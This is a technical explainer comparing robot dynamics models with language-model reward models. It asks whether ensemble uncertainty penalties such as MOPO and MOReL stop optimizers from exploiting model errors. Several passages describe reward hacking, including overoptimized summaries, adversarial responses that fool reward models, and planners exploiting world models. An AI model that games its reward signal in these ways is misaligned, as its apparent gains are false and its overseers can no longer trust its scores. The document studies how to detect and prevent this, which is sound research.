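# Learned reward models and learned dynamics models compared: can uncertainty penalties catch reward exploits?

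## What are dynamics models and reward models, and how are they exploited?

Engineers who train robots and language models often optimize against a learned model because running the real system or asking people for ratings is slow or expensive. In robotics this is usually a dynamics model, also called a world model, which predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. For language models it is a reward model, which scores a response to a prompt and is meant to give high scores to responses people would like. Both kinds of model make errors, and a hard enough search tends to find the errors that raise the score. Exploitation is optimization that raises the score a learned model predicts while the true outcome fails to improve or gets worse. A common remedy in robot control is to subtract a penalty from the score wherever the model is uncertain. Whether this also works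 for reward models depends on how each kind of model errs.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) gives a clear example from robotics. The planner had to make a robot arm pick up a cube and carry it to a goal position. In failed episodes, the world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed it. The model therefore predicted that the cube would move to the goal with the gripper, although the gripper was empty in the actual environment (a physics simulator standing in for a real robot).

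In a similar but earlier case for text, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model's score as the reward. Labelers then compared summaries from models optimized to different degrees with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with heavier optimization the labelers' judgments diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. A chatbot's score can likewise rise as its answers get worse. Researchers call this pattern overoptimization.

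### How the two models learn

A dynamics model learns by regression. The data are logged transitions: the system was in state $s_t$, the controller took action $a_t$, and the next state turned out to be $s_{t+1}$. In the simplest version, training minimizes the squared error between prediction and observation:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \lVert s_{t+1} - f_\theta(s_t, a_t)\rVert^2$$

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, instead had the network output a Gaussian distribution, with a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a covariance $\Sigma_\theta$ for each state and action. The loss is then the negative log likelihood of what happened, which up to constants is

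$$L(\theta) = \sum_t [\mu_\theta - s_{t+1}]^\top \Sigma_\theta^{-1} [\mu_\theta - s_{t+1}] + \log\det\Sigma_\theta$$

The first term is again the squared error, given less weight where the network predicts a wide spread. The second term penalizes wide spreads. A "latent" dynamics model makes the same kind of prediction in a learned feature space. Sommer and Schilling's models handle camera images this way.

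Neither loss includes reward. A separate function scores the predicted states, for instance by measuring the distance to the goal, so an error in the dynamics model affects the score indirectly. The error can also grow, because planning feeds each prediction back in as the next input. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) points out that predicted and real trajectories can diverge quickly after a contact event even when the single-step error is small.

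A reward model has no next state to regress on. Labelers look at two responses to a prompt $x$ and pick the better one; write $y_w$ for the response they picked and $y_l$ for the other. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, in which the probability that $y_w$ wins is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes

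$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that could already summarize, gave it an extra output that returns a single number, and trained it in this way. The dataset they released holds 64,832 comparisons.

This makes the reward model a classifier of pairs. Its loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change the loss. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point afterwards by shifting the scores until the human-written summaries averaged 0. A gap of 3 between two responses means that the higher-scoring one should win about 95% of comparisons, but a score of 3 has no such meaning on its own. After training, however, the optimizer receives $r(x,y)$ for one response at a time and maximizes it, even for responses that nobody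 has compared with anything.

### What does the optimizing

In robotics, the standard optimizer is a planner, often the cross-entropy method. It samples many candidate action sequences, runs each through the dynamics model, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and samples the next batch near them. After a few rounds (sometimes only one), the controller executes the first action or first few actions and plans again from the robot's new state, which is called model predictive control. The version that Sommer and Schilling used for comparison simulated 9,000 trajectories per decision. Their own planner, a neural network trained on gradients through the world model, needed nine, and this was the planner that produced the phantom grasps.

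*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever et al., 2021) compared the reward a planner predicted with the reward it then obtained. The planner rarely overestimated its reward when it used the true simulator as its model, but often did with a learned model. The worst case was a simulated humanoid, where the planner overestimated its reward at nearly every time step and found action sequences that, according to the model, let the body float in mid-air. Prediction error was also a poor guide to planning performance. When models were trained on longer and longer prediction horizons, the squared error kept falling, but the reward obtained eventually dropped. A model can have a very low average error on logged data and still be wrong in a few places that a planner can find.

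For language models, the optimizer is usually reinforcement learning. The model being trained (the "policy") writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-*n* sampling is a simpler alternative that doesn't change the weights. It draws *n* responses from the model, scores them all with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A larger *n* still selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

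Reinforcement learning normally comes with a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy's output distribution close to that of its starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used one, and Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward as

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. They give two reasons for it. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. Planners have rough equivalents. *Back on Track* (2026) draws candidate plans from a distribution centered on the action an existing policy would take, because implausible actions push the world model off its training data and yield errors that the planner can exploit. Sommer and Schilling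 limit planned actions to a set number of standard deviations of the demonstrated ones, and the phantom grasps appeared all the same.

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, whether or not the reward model is accurate where the policy ends up. Stiennon and colleagues produced overoptimized summaries by varying $\beta$. A large $\beta$ would have prevented the decline in quality, but also much of the improvement that came before it.

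### Where learned rewards remain in use

Developers now use learned reward models alongside automatic checks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that developers use verifiable rewards mainly for mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, researchers have recently turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model judges one by one.

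*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the large language model GLM-5, describes a hybrid of this kind for general tasks such as writing, translation and role-play. Rule-based functions give precise signals but cover only what a deterministic rule can express. Outcome reward models, the scalar kind described above, give low-variance scores and train efficiently, but are more susceptible to reward hacking, the usual term for exploitation in language-model work. Generative reward models, which are language models that produce an evaluation, are more resistant to hacking but give noisier scores. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also rates rule-based rewards as less open to hacking. Scalar reward models are therefore still used where nobody can write a rule, and they are the exploitable part of the hybrid. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking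 in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that even in mathematics, it is hard to write a rule for whether a proof is correct.

### Uncertainty and the penalty

The uncertainty penalty directly targets what the model has not learned. Chua and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty in a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system, such as sensor noise, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would vanish with unlimited data. Exploitation concerns epistemic uncertainty, which the Gaussian model's predicted variance does not measure. On out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, that variance can take arbitrary values.

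The standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of the model, each trained separately. Chua and colleagues trained each copy on its own resampled version of the dataset and found five copies sufficient. For reward models, engineers vary the data split or the random seed. The copies' predictions agree where data are plentiful, because all the copies have to fit the same observations. Where data are missing, little constrains the predictions, and random differences between training runs make them diverge. The standard deviation of the predictions, known as ensemble disagreement, is used as the uncertainty estimate.

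In its general form the penalized objective is the mean score minus a multiple of the disagreement:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x) - \lambda\,\text{std}\big(f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)\big)$$

With reward models, $x$ is a prompt and response, and $f_k$ is the score from the $k$-th copy. With dynamics models, the planner reduces the reward at each step by a measure of how much the copies' predictions of the next state differ, and $\lambda$ also converts that measure into units of reward. MOPO and MOReL, algorithms for learning control from a fixed dataset, both penalize uncertain states in roughly this way.

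Suppose five reward models score one answer at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another at 4.5, 1.0, 3.0, 0.5 and 3.5. The second answer has the higher mean, 2.5 to 2.0. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the standard deviation, with $\lambda = 1$, lowers the second answer to about 1.0 and the first to about 1.9, so the first now ranks higher. Now suppose all five models score a third, bad answer at 4.0. The models don't disagree, so the answer gets no penalty and ranks above both others whatever the value of $\lambda$. Averaging doesn't remove the error either, because all five models err in the same direction.

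### Unfamiliar inputs and adversarial ones

A learned model can still be accurate on out-of-distribution inputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and then tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%).

An adversarial example is an input, found by optimization, on which a model is confidently wrong, even though the model does not make this kind of error on most inputs about as far from the data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. Leading reward models gave high scores to some of its responses that had no punctuation or had random text in the middle.

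The success of an attack depended heavily on the search method. In a test on 128 prompts, Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as a strict success if the target model scored the response above average while a gold reward model, a stronger one that stands in for human judgment, put it in the bottom 5%. Two older methods, which swap in synonyms or change the style, never succeeded with fifty attempts per prompt. The trained attacker succeeded on 93% of training prompts and on every test prompt. These results don't cleanly measure how rare such inputs are, since the older methods make only small changes to the text. Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs also overlap. Bukharin and colleagues kept only attacks on which their reward models disagreed unusually strongly, and treated those as out-of-distribution. But an input is out-of-distribution because it lies far from the training data,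 whereas it is adversarial if the model's error on it is much larger than on similar inputs. A penalty that relies on uncertainty rising gradually should therefore cope much better with unfamiliar inputs than with isolated errors.

Many people who work on dynamics models expect uncertainty to be high where a model is exploited. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) hold that imperfect models make exploitation essentially unavoidable, but that in practice it is concentrated where epistemic uncertainty is high, citing the papers that introduced MOPO and MOReL. Their examples of exploitation include agents that teleport through the walls of a simulated maze. Lutter and colleagues found that their planners exploited ensembles of five models, and they conclude that ensembles are not sufficient to prevent exploitation. However, they averaged over the ensemble members and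 did not subtract an uncertainty penalty.

The argument against using the uncertainty penalty on reward models is therefore that their errors follow a different pattern. A dynamics model's errors grow gradually with distance from the data, while a reward model's do not, because some are biases that every copy of the model shares, such as overrating long or flattering answers, and others are isolated inputs that score too high. If so, the penalty should work on a dynamics model, because the copies start to disagree before the error is large enough to exploit. It should fail on a reward model, because the optimizer can reach a large error without crossing any region where the copies disagree.

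## How do uncertainty penalties protect a planner from its dynamics model?

An uncertainty penalty protects a planner only if the model is uncertain where it is wrong. The usual reason to expect this of dynamics models is smoothness. If neither the physical system nor the model responds abruptly to small changes, a model that is accurate at one point cannot be badly wrong right next to it.

### How fast error can grow away from the data

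A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never moves its output by more than $Ld$. Write $z$ for a state and action together, $T(z)$ for the next state of the real system and $\hat T(z)$ for the model's prediction, and ignore randomness. Suppose that $T$ has constant $L$, that $\hat T$ has constant $L'$, and that the model errs by at most $e$ on the training data. For an input $z$ whose nearest data point $z_0$ lies at distance $d$, the triangle inequality gives

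$$\lVert \hat T(z) - T(z)\rVert \le \lVert \hat T(z) - \hat T(z_0)\rVert + \lVert \hat T(z_0) - T(z_0)\rVert + \lVert T(z_0) - T(z)\rVert$$

Between a data point and an input at distance $d$ from it, the real system's response changes by at most $Ld$ and the model's prediction by at most $L'd$. The error at the data point is at most $e$, so the error at distance $d$ is at most $e + (L + L')d$. With $e = 0.01$ and $L + L' = 3$, the limit is 0.04 at $d = 0.01$ and 0.31 at $d = 0.1$, so a planner can encounter a large error only by moving away from the data.

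The bound is useful only if the constants are small. With $L + L' = 300$, the bound at $d = 0.01$ is 3.01, about 75 times as high. Contact makes $L$ large, because a gripper that is a millimeter off may miss the cube. Chua and colleagues chose neural networks partly because they can represent such abrupt changes, but such a network can also have a large $L'$, and ordinary training does nothing to keep $L'$ small. A large error very close to the data, as in an adversarial example, requires at least one large constant.

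The distance also has to be a useful measure of similarity. A robot's state mixes angles with velocities, so which data point is nearest depends on how an engineer scales them. For camera images, distance in pixel values is a poor guide to whether two scenes will develop alike. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this by deriving its distance measure from a learned model of the dynamics.

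Even with small constants, the bound limits the error but doesn't determine whether an ensemble will reveal it. If two models both satisfy the bound, their predictions can differ by at most twice its value, so strong disagreement proves that at least one of them has a large error. Smooth models can also share an error, so agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. The penalty therefore also depends on the assumption that the predictions of separately trained models diverge as their errors grow, which only experiments can test.

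### PETS: averaging over an ensemble

Chua and colleagues' PETS algorithm (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) uses an ensemble without subtracting an uncertainty penalty. To score a sequence of actions, it makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each to one of five networks. Each particle moves to a state drawn at random from its network's predicted distribution, and this repeats up to the planning horizon. Particles keep the same network throughout in one variant and switch to a random network at every step in another. The score is the total reward averaged over the particles, and the cross-entropy method searches for the sequence with the highest score. Averaging lowers the score of an exploit that works on only some of the networks, but a large enough overestimate by a single network can still give that exploit the highest score.

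On four simulated control tasks, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, which learns without a dynamics model, in fewer than 100 trials. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO and 8 times fewer than the more efficient Soft Actor-Critic. When Chua and colleagues varied the model, the probabilistic ensemble did best overall and a single deterministic network did worst. Lutter and colleagues later found that an ensemble of deterministic models doubled the reward on a task of swinging a ball into a cup, and added up to 20% on the other tasks they could solve. Some planned trajectories still sent the ball through the closed end of the cup.

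As a second safeguard, PETS adds the data from each trial to its dataset and retrains the networks. If the planner exploits a model error, it doesn't get the predicted reward on the real system, and the next models learn from that failure.

### MOPO: from one-step error to a lower bound on return

Offline learning removes this second safeguard, because the algorithm must produce a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) from a fixed dataset, without trying anything on the real system. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) derives a penalty for this setting, starting from the error in one predicted step and ending with a guarantee about whole episodes.

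Let $\eta_M(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy $\pi$. This is the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its value for some $\gamma$ just below 1. Let $\eta_{\hat M}(\pi)$ be the return the model predicts. To compare them, imagine following the model for the first $j$ steps and the real system after that. With $j = 0$ this gives the true return, and as $j$ grows it approaches the predicted one. Raising $j$ by one swaps a single real transition for a predicted one, so the whole gap is a sum of one-step gaps:

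$$\eta_{\hat M}(\pi) - \eta_M(\pi) = \gamma\,\bar{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[V(s')]\Big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the return the policy would earn in the real system from state $s$ onwards. The bracket compares the value of the next state the model predicts with the value of the real next state. The barred average adds up the discounted steps along the policy's trajectories inside the model, so the algorithm can sample them without running the real system.

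A prediction error matters only as far as it changes $V$. If $V$ is Lipschitz with constant $L_v$ and the system is deterministic, the bracket is at most $L_v$ times the prediction error. Yu and colleagues also give a version that assumes only bounded rewards, which they prefer because the smoothness of $V$ is generally impossible to verify. But that version measures error by total variation distance, which takes its maximum value for any error in a deterministic prediction, however small, so only the Lipschitz version can benefit from staying close to the data.

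Now suppose some function $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the one-step error for every state and action. Yu and colleagues call this an admissible error estimator. Set $\lambda = \gamma L_v$ and subtract $\lambda u$ from the reward at each step. The deductions are then at least as large as anything the model's errors could have added, which makes the penalized return a lower bound on the true one:

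$$\eta_M(\pi) \ge \bar{\mathbb{E}}\big[r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)\big]$$

The distance bound $e + (L + L')d$ is an admissible estimator, so its values can be used to bound how much the model overstates a policy's return. If $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_v = 1$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100. The model then overstates a policy's return by at most 4 if the policy stays within 0.01 of the data, but by up to 31 at a distance of 0.1.

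A policy with a high penalized return must have a true return at least as high, however the policy was found. Yu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return this caution can sacrifice. The learned policy's return is at least that of any other policy $\pi$, minus $2\lambda$ times the sum of $u$ along $\pi$'s trajectories. This sum should be small for the policy that collected the data, because the model was trained on those situations, so the learned policy should roughly match or improve on that policy.

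The proof would hold even if the model's errors were isolated rather than growing gradually, provided $u$ were large at every one of them. Gradual errors matter because they make it plausible that an engineer can build such a $u$ from the data. But $u$ has to be large enough at every input that optimization can reach, because a single exception is enough to bring exploitation back.

In practice nobody has an admissible estimator. By default, MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". It differs from ensemble disagreement, which is how *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in methods of this type. Chua and colleagues had warned that the predicted standard deviation can take arbitrary values away from the data. The weight $\lambda$ must also be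 tuned.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a benchmark of logged data from simulated robots, using three robots and four kinds of dataset. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. MOPO scored higher than MBPO, the unpenalized algorithm it builds on, in 11 of the 12 settings, though often by less than the variation between training runs. They also tested two tasks that required behavior outside the data. In one, a half-cheetah had to jump, but the data showed it running. In the other, an ant-like robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, but the data showed it running straight ahead. They compared several penalties on these tasks, including one that used the model's true error, computed from the simulator. The table gives average returns.

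| Penalty | Half-cheetah, D4RL mixed data | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |
| True model error | 6,984 | 3,819 | not measured |

On the D4RL data, the penalty made no difference to the half-cheetah's average return. It made a large difference on the two new tasks, but only the ant comparison is clear-cut, because the jumping result without a penalty varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 5,625). On the jumping task, a penalty based on the learned spread worked about as well as one based on the true error. With MOPO, the ant could learn to run at 45 degrees, but not at 60 or 90, which are further from the data.

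The penalty lowered the score in only one D4RL setting, a one-legged hopper with data that were half expert. MOPO, which uses the penalty, scored 23.7 there, compared with 56.0 for MBPO without a penalty and 111.9 for imitating the data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) states more generally that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

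### MOReL: stopping where the models disagree

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaces the graded penalty with a threshold. It divides state-action pairs into known ones, where the model's error is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$, and unknown ones. Inside the model, any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the policy stays forever and receives a large negative reward at every step. An exploit that relies on an unknown pair therefore ends in the worst possible outcome. MOPO is more lenient, since a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

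In practice, the algorithm trains four networks on the same data, each with different starting weights and a different data order. It treats an input as unknown if the largest distance between any two of their predictions exceeds a threshold.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the starting states are known exactly and no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, the return in the pessimistic model can exceed the true return by at most

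$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

This limit is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it comes to 198, while possible returns only run from −100 to 100. The theory shows which quantities matter, but it doesn't guarantee how well any particular policy will perform.

The experiments are more reassuring. Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots, using five datasets for each robot, and it had the best average result in 12 of the 20 settings. Each dataset was equivalent to a million time steps. They also trained policies in the same kind of model without the HALT state. These policies did well at first, but on three of the four robots their real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred steps of policy improvement, which is the pattern exploitation produces. With HALT, real performance rose almost steadily. The return in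 the pessimistic model stayed close to the true return and never substantially exceeded it.

On D4RL, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO averaged 36.6. The gap overstates MOReL's advantage, because *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) points out that MOReL's scores come from a later version of the benchmark with better data. MOReL's HALT state is still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off predicted trajectories in a way that is mathematically equivalent to a HALT state with zero reward instead of a negative one.

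### Do the penalties track the model's errors?

Lu and colleagues tested directly whether penalties track the model's errors, since good returns alone don't prove that they do. They trained policies in learned models with no penalty and picked the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their true returns. They then loaded each state and action from these policies' imagined trajectories into the simulator and recorded what actually came next. This gave the model's true error at every step of an exploited trajectory, which they compared with the penalties.

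The measure of ensemble disagreement was a standard deviation that combines the spread between the networks with the spread each network predicts. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.79 on the hopper and 0.61 on the half-cheetah, where 1 would mean that the penalty and the error rank all steps identically. MOPO's penalty reached 0.73 and 0.58, and MOReL's 0.75 and 0.58. MOPO's learned spread is therefore less arbitrary in practice than Chua and colleagues' warning suggests. Two other penalties from the literature, both based on comparing probability distributions, had almost no correlation with the error on the half-cheetah.

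For half-cheetah, the same standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error on logged data from other policies, but the correlation was about a quarter lower on the trajectories that the penalty is meant to catch. Lu and colleagues conclude that better penalties are needed for the errors that arise in practice.

They also found that error came in spikes as a trajectory left the data, rather than rising steadily, and that predictions could become accurate again after a spike. This is consistent with the distance bound, which limits only how large the error can be, but it makes distance alone a poor warning sign. Lu and colleagues therefore tested how well the penalties identify large errors and distance from the data. Given one step from the worst 10% of errors and one from the rest, ensemble disagreement was higher for the worse step 90% of the time. Given one of the 10% of steps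 farthest from any data point and one from the rest, it was higher for the farther step 79% of the time. The penalties could also be low far from the data, which is desirable where the model is accurate.

Rare errors were harder to isolate. For the worst 1% of steps, the ranking was right 93% of the time, but the average precision was only 0.25, so roughly three in four alarms were false. That is still far better than chance, and false alarms mainly reduce performance, whereas the planner can exploit an error spike that the penalty misses.

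This test is limited because its policies were trained without a penalty, so nothing pushed them toward inputs where the error is high and the penalty low. A planner that optimizes the penalized score does search for such inputs. Kidambi and colleagues cover that case by comparing pessimistic and true returns for policies trained against the pessimistic model, but they test only four simulated robots and one search method. A stronger search might find adversarial plans that defeat the penalty. More recent evidence on calibration is limited, though Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that a model's errors and its ensemble's uncertainty largely overlap in a small maze.

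Lu and colleagues also found that the original settings were poor. With disagreement as the penalty, predicted trajectories of 20 steps instead of at most 5, and a rule that adjusts $\lambda$ automatically, a single configuration averaged 49.0 on D4RL, 43% above MOPO. Tuning each task separately raised the average to 65.2. On the hopper task with half-expert data, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 using MOPO's own type of penalty, but with $\lambda$ at about 39 and trajectories of 43 steps. The MOPO experiments had used only 1 and 5 for each of these settings. MOPO's failure on that task was therefore largely due to poor tuning, which is hard to correct without testing policies on the real system.

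### Failure with a perfect model

If penalties work by keeping a policy away from model errors, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned dynamics with the simulator and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. With no model error there is no uncertainty, so these penalties all become zero, and algorithms that differ only in their penalties become identical.

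Performance collapsed on most of the hopper and walker datasets. MOBILE, a strong recent algorithm with an uncertainty penalty, scored 106.6 on the hopper's medium-quality data with a learned model but 17.2 with the true dynamics. Its scores on the three walker datasets fell from between 88 and 115 to below 8. Two of the three half-cheetah scores barely changed, and the third fell 22%.

The cause lies in how these algorithms save computation and limit compounding error. They don't simulate whole episodes. They start from a state in the dataset, run the model for a small number of steps $k$, and rely on a learned value function $Q$ for everything after that. Training repeatedly adjusts $Q$ with the update

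$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

which moves the value of a state and action toward the reward plus the estimated value of what follows. Some states are so far from the data that no policy can reach them before step $k$. Such a state only ever appears as $s'$, on the right-hand side. Its value feeds into other values, but no update ever corrects it. If it happens to be too high, the policy steers toward it, and the overestimate spreads. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.

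They confirmed the mechanism in a simple two-dimensional world where the true dynamics are addition. When they trained on 10-step trajectories in 30-step episodes, the resulting policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Inserting the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states encountered, solved the problem. On D4RL, the policy's rewards in the learned model stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true rewards. Those rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the values that $Q$ reached.

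Uncertainty penalties may therefore help partly by accident. Dynamics models are more uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalizing uncertainty also discourages the planner from visiting those states. Sims and colleagues found a positive correlation between standard dynamics penalties and the disagreement of an ensemble of value functions, which marks edge-of-reach states. Their method, RAVL, drops the dynamics penalty and uses the lowest estimate from several value functions. It roughly matched the best penalized algorithms with learned models and kept working with the true dynamics, scoring 101.6 on the hopper data where MOBILE had dropped to 17.2.

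A penalized algorithm's higher D4RL score could therefore come from avoiding model errors, avoiding edge-of-reach states (those reachable only at a trajectory's last step), or both. The same ambiguity affects Lu and colleagues' gains from longer trajectories, which leave fewer edge-of-reach states. It doesn't affect the correlations they measured between the penalty and the true error, because those involve no value function.

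Sims and colleagues attribute their result to the high accuracy of the models on D4RL, and they treat model error as a separate problem for which a penalty may still be appropriate. The edge-of-reach problem cannot occur in PETS, because PETS adds up predicted rewards over its planning horizon and has no value function. The planners that Lutter and colleagues tested had no value function either, so when their humanoid floated in mid-air, the dynamics model was at fault.

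## Are the errors of dynamics models really gradual?

In much of robotics, the dynamics are smooth enough for a model's error to grow gradually, but contact dynamics are not. Planners have also found large model errors in tasks without contact.

### Why gradual error is plausible

A short list of numbers can describe the state of many robots. The simulated tasks in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) range from a cart balancing a pole, with 5 observed numbers and 1 action, to a four-legged "ant", with 111 observed numbers and 8 actions. When the list is short, a modest dataset can cover most of the situations a planner will reach. The physics is also smooth as long as nothing collides, since slightly more torque produces slightly more speed. The training target is a measurement of what happened next, so it doesn't depend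 on anyone's judgment.

*When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which introduced the MBPO algorithm, supports this with a direct measurement. The experimenters trained a model on data from one policy, kept improving the policy, and measured the model's error on each intermediate version. The error rose as the policy diverged from the one that collected the data. With more training data, the error started lower and rose less steeply. However, these figures are averages over the states each policy visits, and an average can rise smoothly even if it comes from a few large errors that policies encounter more and more often. Lu and colleagues found error spikes along individual trajectories, which is consistent with this possibility.

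In the easiest tasks, planners find nothing to exploit. Boney and colleagues had an accurate model of the cart-pole after a few episodes of data. Their planners stayed close to that data, and a penalty on unfamiliar plans made no noticeable difference.

### Contact makes the true dynamics jump

When a foot hits the floor, its velocity drops to zero almost instantly, and a tiny difference before contact can change what happens next. For example, which way a cube tips after landing on a corner depends on which side of the corner its center of mass is. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) argues that neural networks are badly suited to such abrupt changes, because standard training tends to select the smoothest function that fits the data.

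Suppose a cube moves 10 cm if the gripper closes within 1 cm of its center and otherwise stays put. If the nearest training examples are at 0.8 cm and 1.2 cm, a smooth network will fit roughly a ramp between them. At 1.05 cm, only 0.15 cm from the nearest example, it predicts a movement of nearly 4 cm, although the real cube doesn't move. A planner can exploit this error whenever a near miss takes less effort than a proper grasp.

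Parmar and colleagues measured the effect by varying only the stiffness of the ground. In their simplest test, a point mass falls onto ground that behaves like a damped spring, and a network predicts the mass's velocity after one second, given its initial velocity. They trained 100 networks on soft ground and 100 on ground 25 times as stiff, each on its own 20 noisy examples. On the stiff ground, the squared error was about five times as high and the variance between the networks about four times as high. The higher variance helps an uncertainty penalty. Separately trained networks blur the jump in different ways, so their predictions differ more where contact makes them wrong. Lutter and colleagues also found that their ensembles' predictions spread out when a robot finger touched the object it was meant to spin or a walker's feet touched the floor.

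More data helps less when contact is stiff. In a second experiment, networks learned to predict the motion of a cube thrown onto a floor of one of three stiffnesses. Going from 50 to 5,000 recorded throws reduced the gap between test and training error more than a hundredfold on the two softer floors, but less than tenfold on the stiffest. When predicting 50 steps ahead, about a third of a second, networks trained on 5,000 throws on the stiffest floor still did worse than those trained on 50 throws on the softest. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the measurements of the starting state are noisy and even the true simulator mispredicts from a noisy start. On the stiffest floor, this unavoidable error made up only about half of the training error in single-step predictions.

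Even the stiffest floor was soft by real standards. The 10 cm cube sank 12 mm into it, whereas real objects often deform too little to see. That stiffness is close to the default in MuJoCo, the simulator behind many robotics benchmarks, so results from those benchmarks probably make error look more gradual than it would be on hardware. However, the experiment had no actions or planner, so it measures the models' error near contact, not how easily a planner can exploit them.

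Lutter and colleagues' ball-in-cup task is more informative about exploitation. Their models predicted collisions correctly when given a fixed sequence of actions, but the ball passed through the cup only in sequences that the planner found. They conclude that the main problem was exploitation close to abrupt changes rather than a general failure to model contact. Tasks in which two moving bodies touch were especially prone to this exploitation.

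They also describe a source of error that doesn't require contact. Engineers often encode a pole's angle by its sine and cosine, so every real state lies on the unit circle. As a model feeds its predictions back in, they drift slightly off the circle, where there are no data and the predicted dynamics are essentially random. Planners commonly exploit these random predictions, even though the points are close to real states. Adding noise to the inputs during training teaches the model to return to the circle. Without that noise, Lutter and colleagues' probabilistic ensemble couldn't solve the ball-in-cup task, but too much noise sharply reduced the reward.

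### Planning as an attack on the model

Boney and colleagues write, "Planning is effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model," where a forward model is a dynamics model. Their main example is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves and ten measurements. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour as quickly as possible while keeping the pressure below a shutdown limit. They trained a network on about half a million steps of normal operation, then used 10,000 rounds of gradient descent to optimize a plan for the next 30 hours. The planned valve settings changed abruptly, the real trajectory differed greatly from the predicted one, and the pressure exceeded the limit.

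This happened even though the reactor has few variables and there was a great deal of data, which would seem to be the best conditions for gradual error. The plan may still have been far from the data, because a plan of 300 steps for three valves contains 900 numbers and the operating data covered only the kinds of sequences that ordinary controllers produce.

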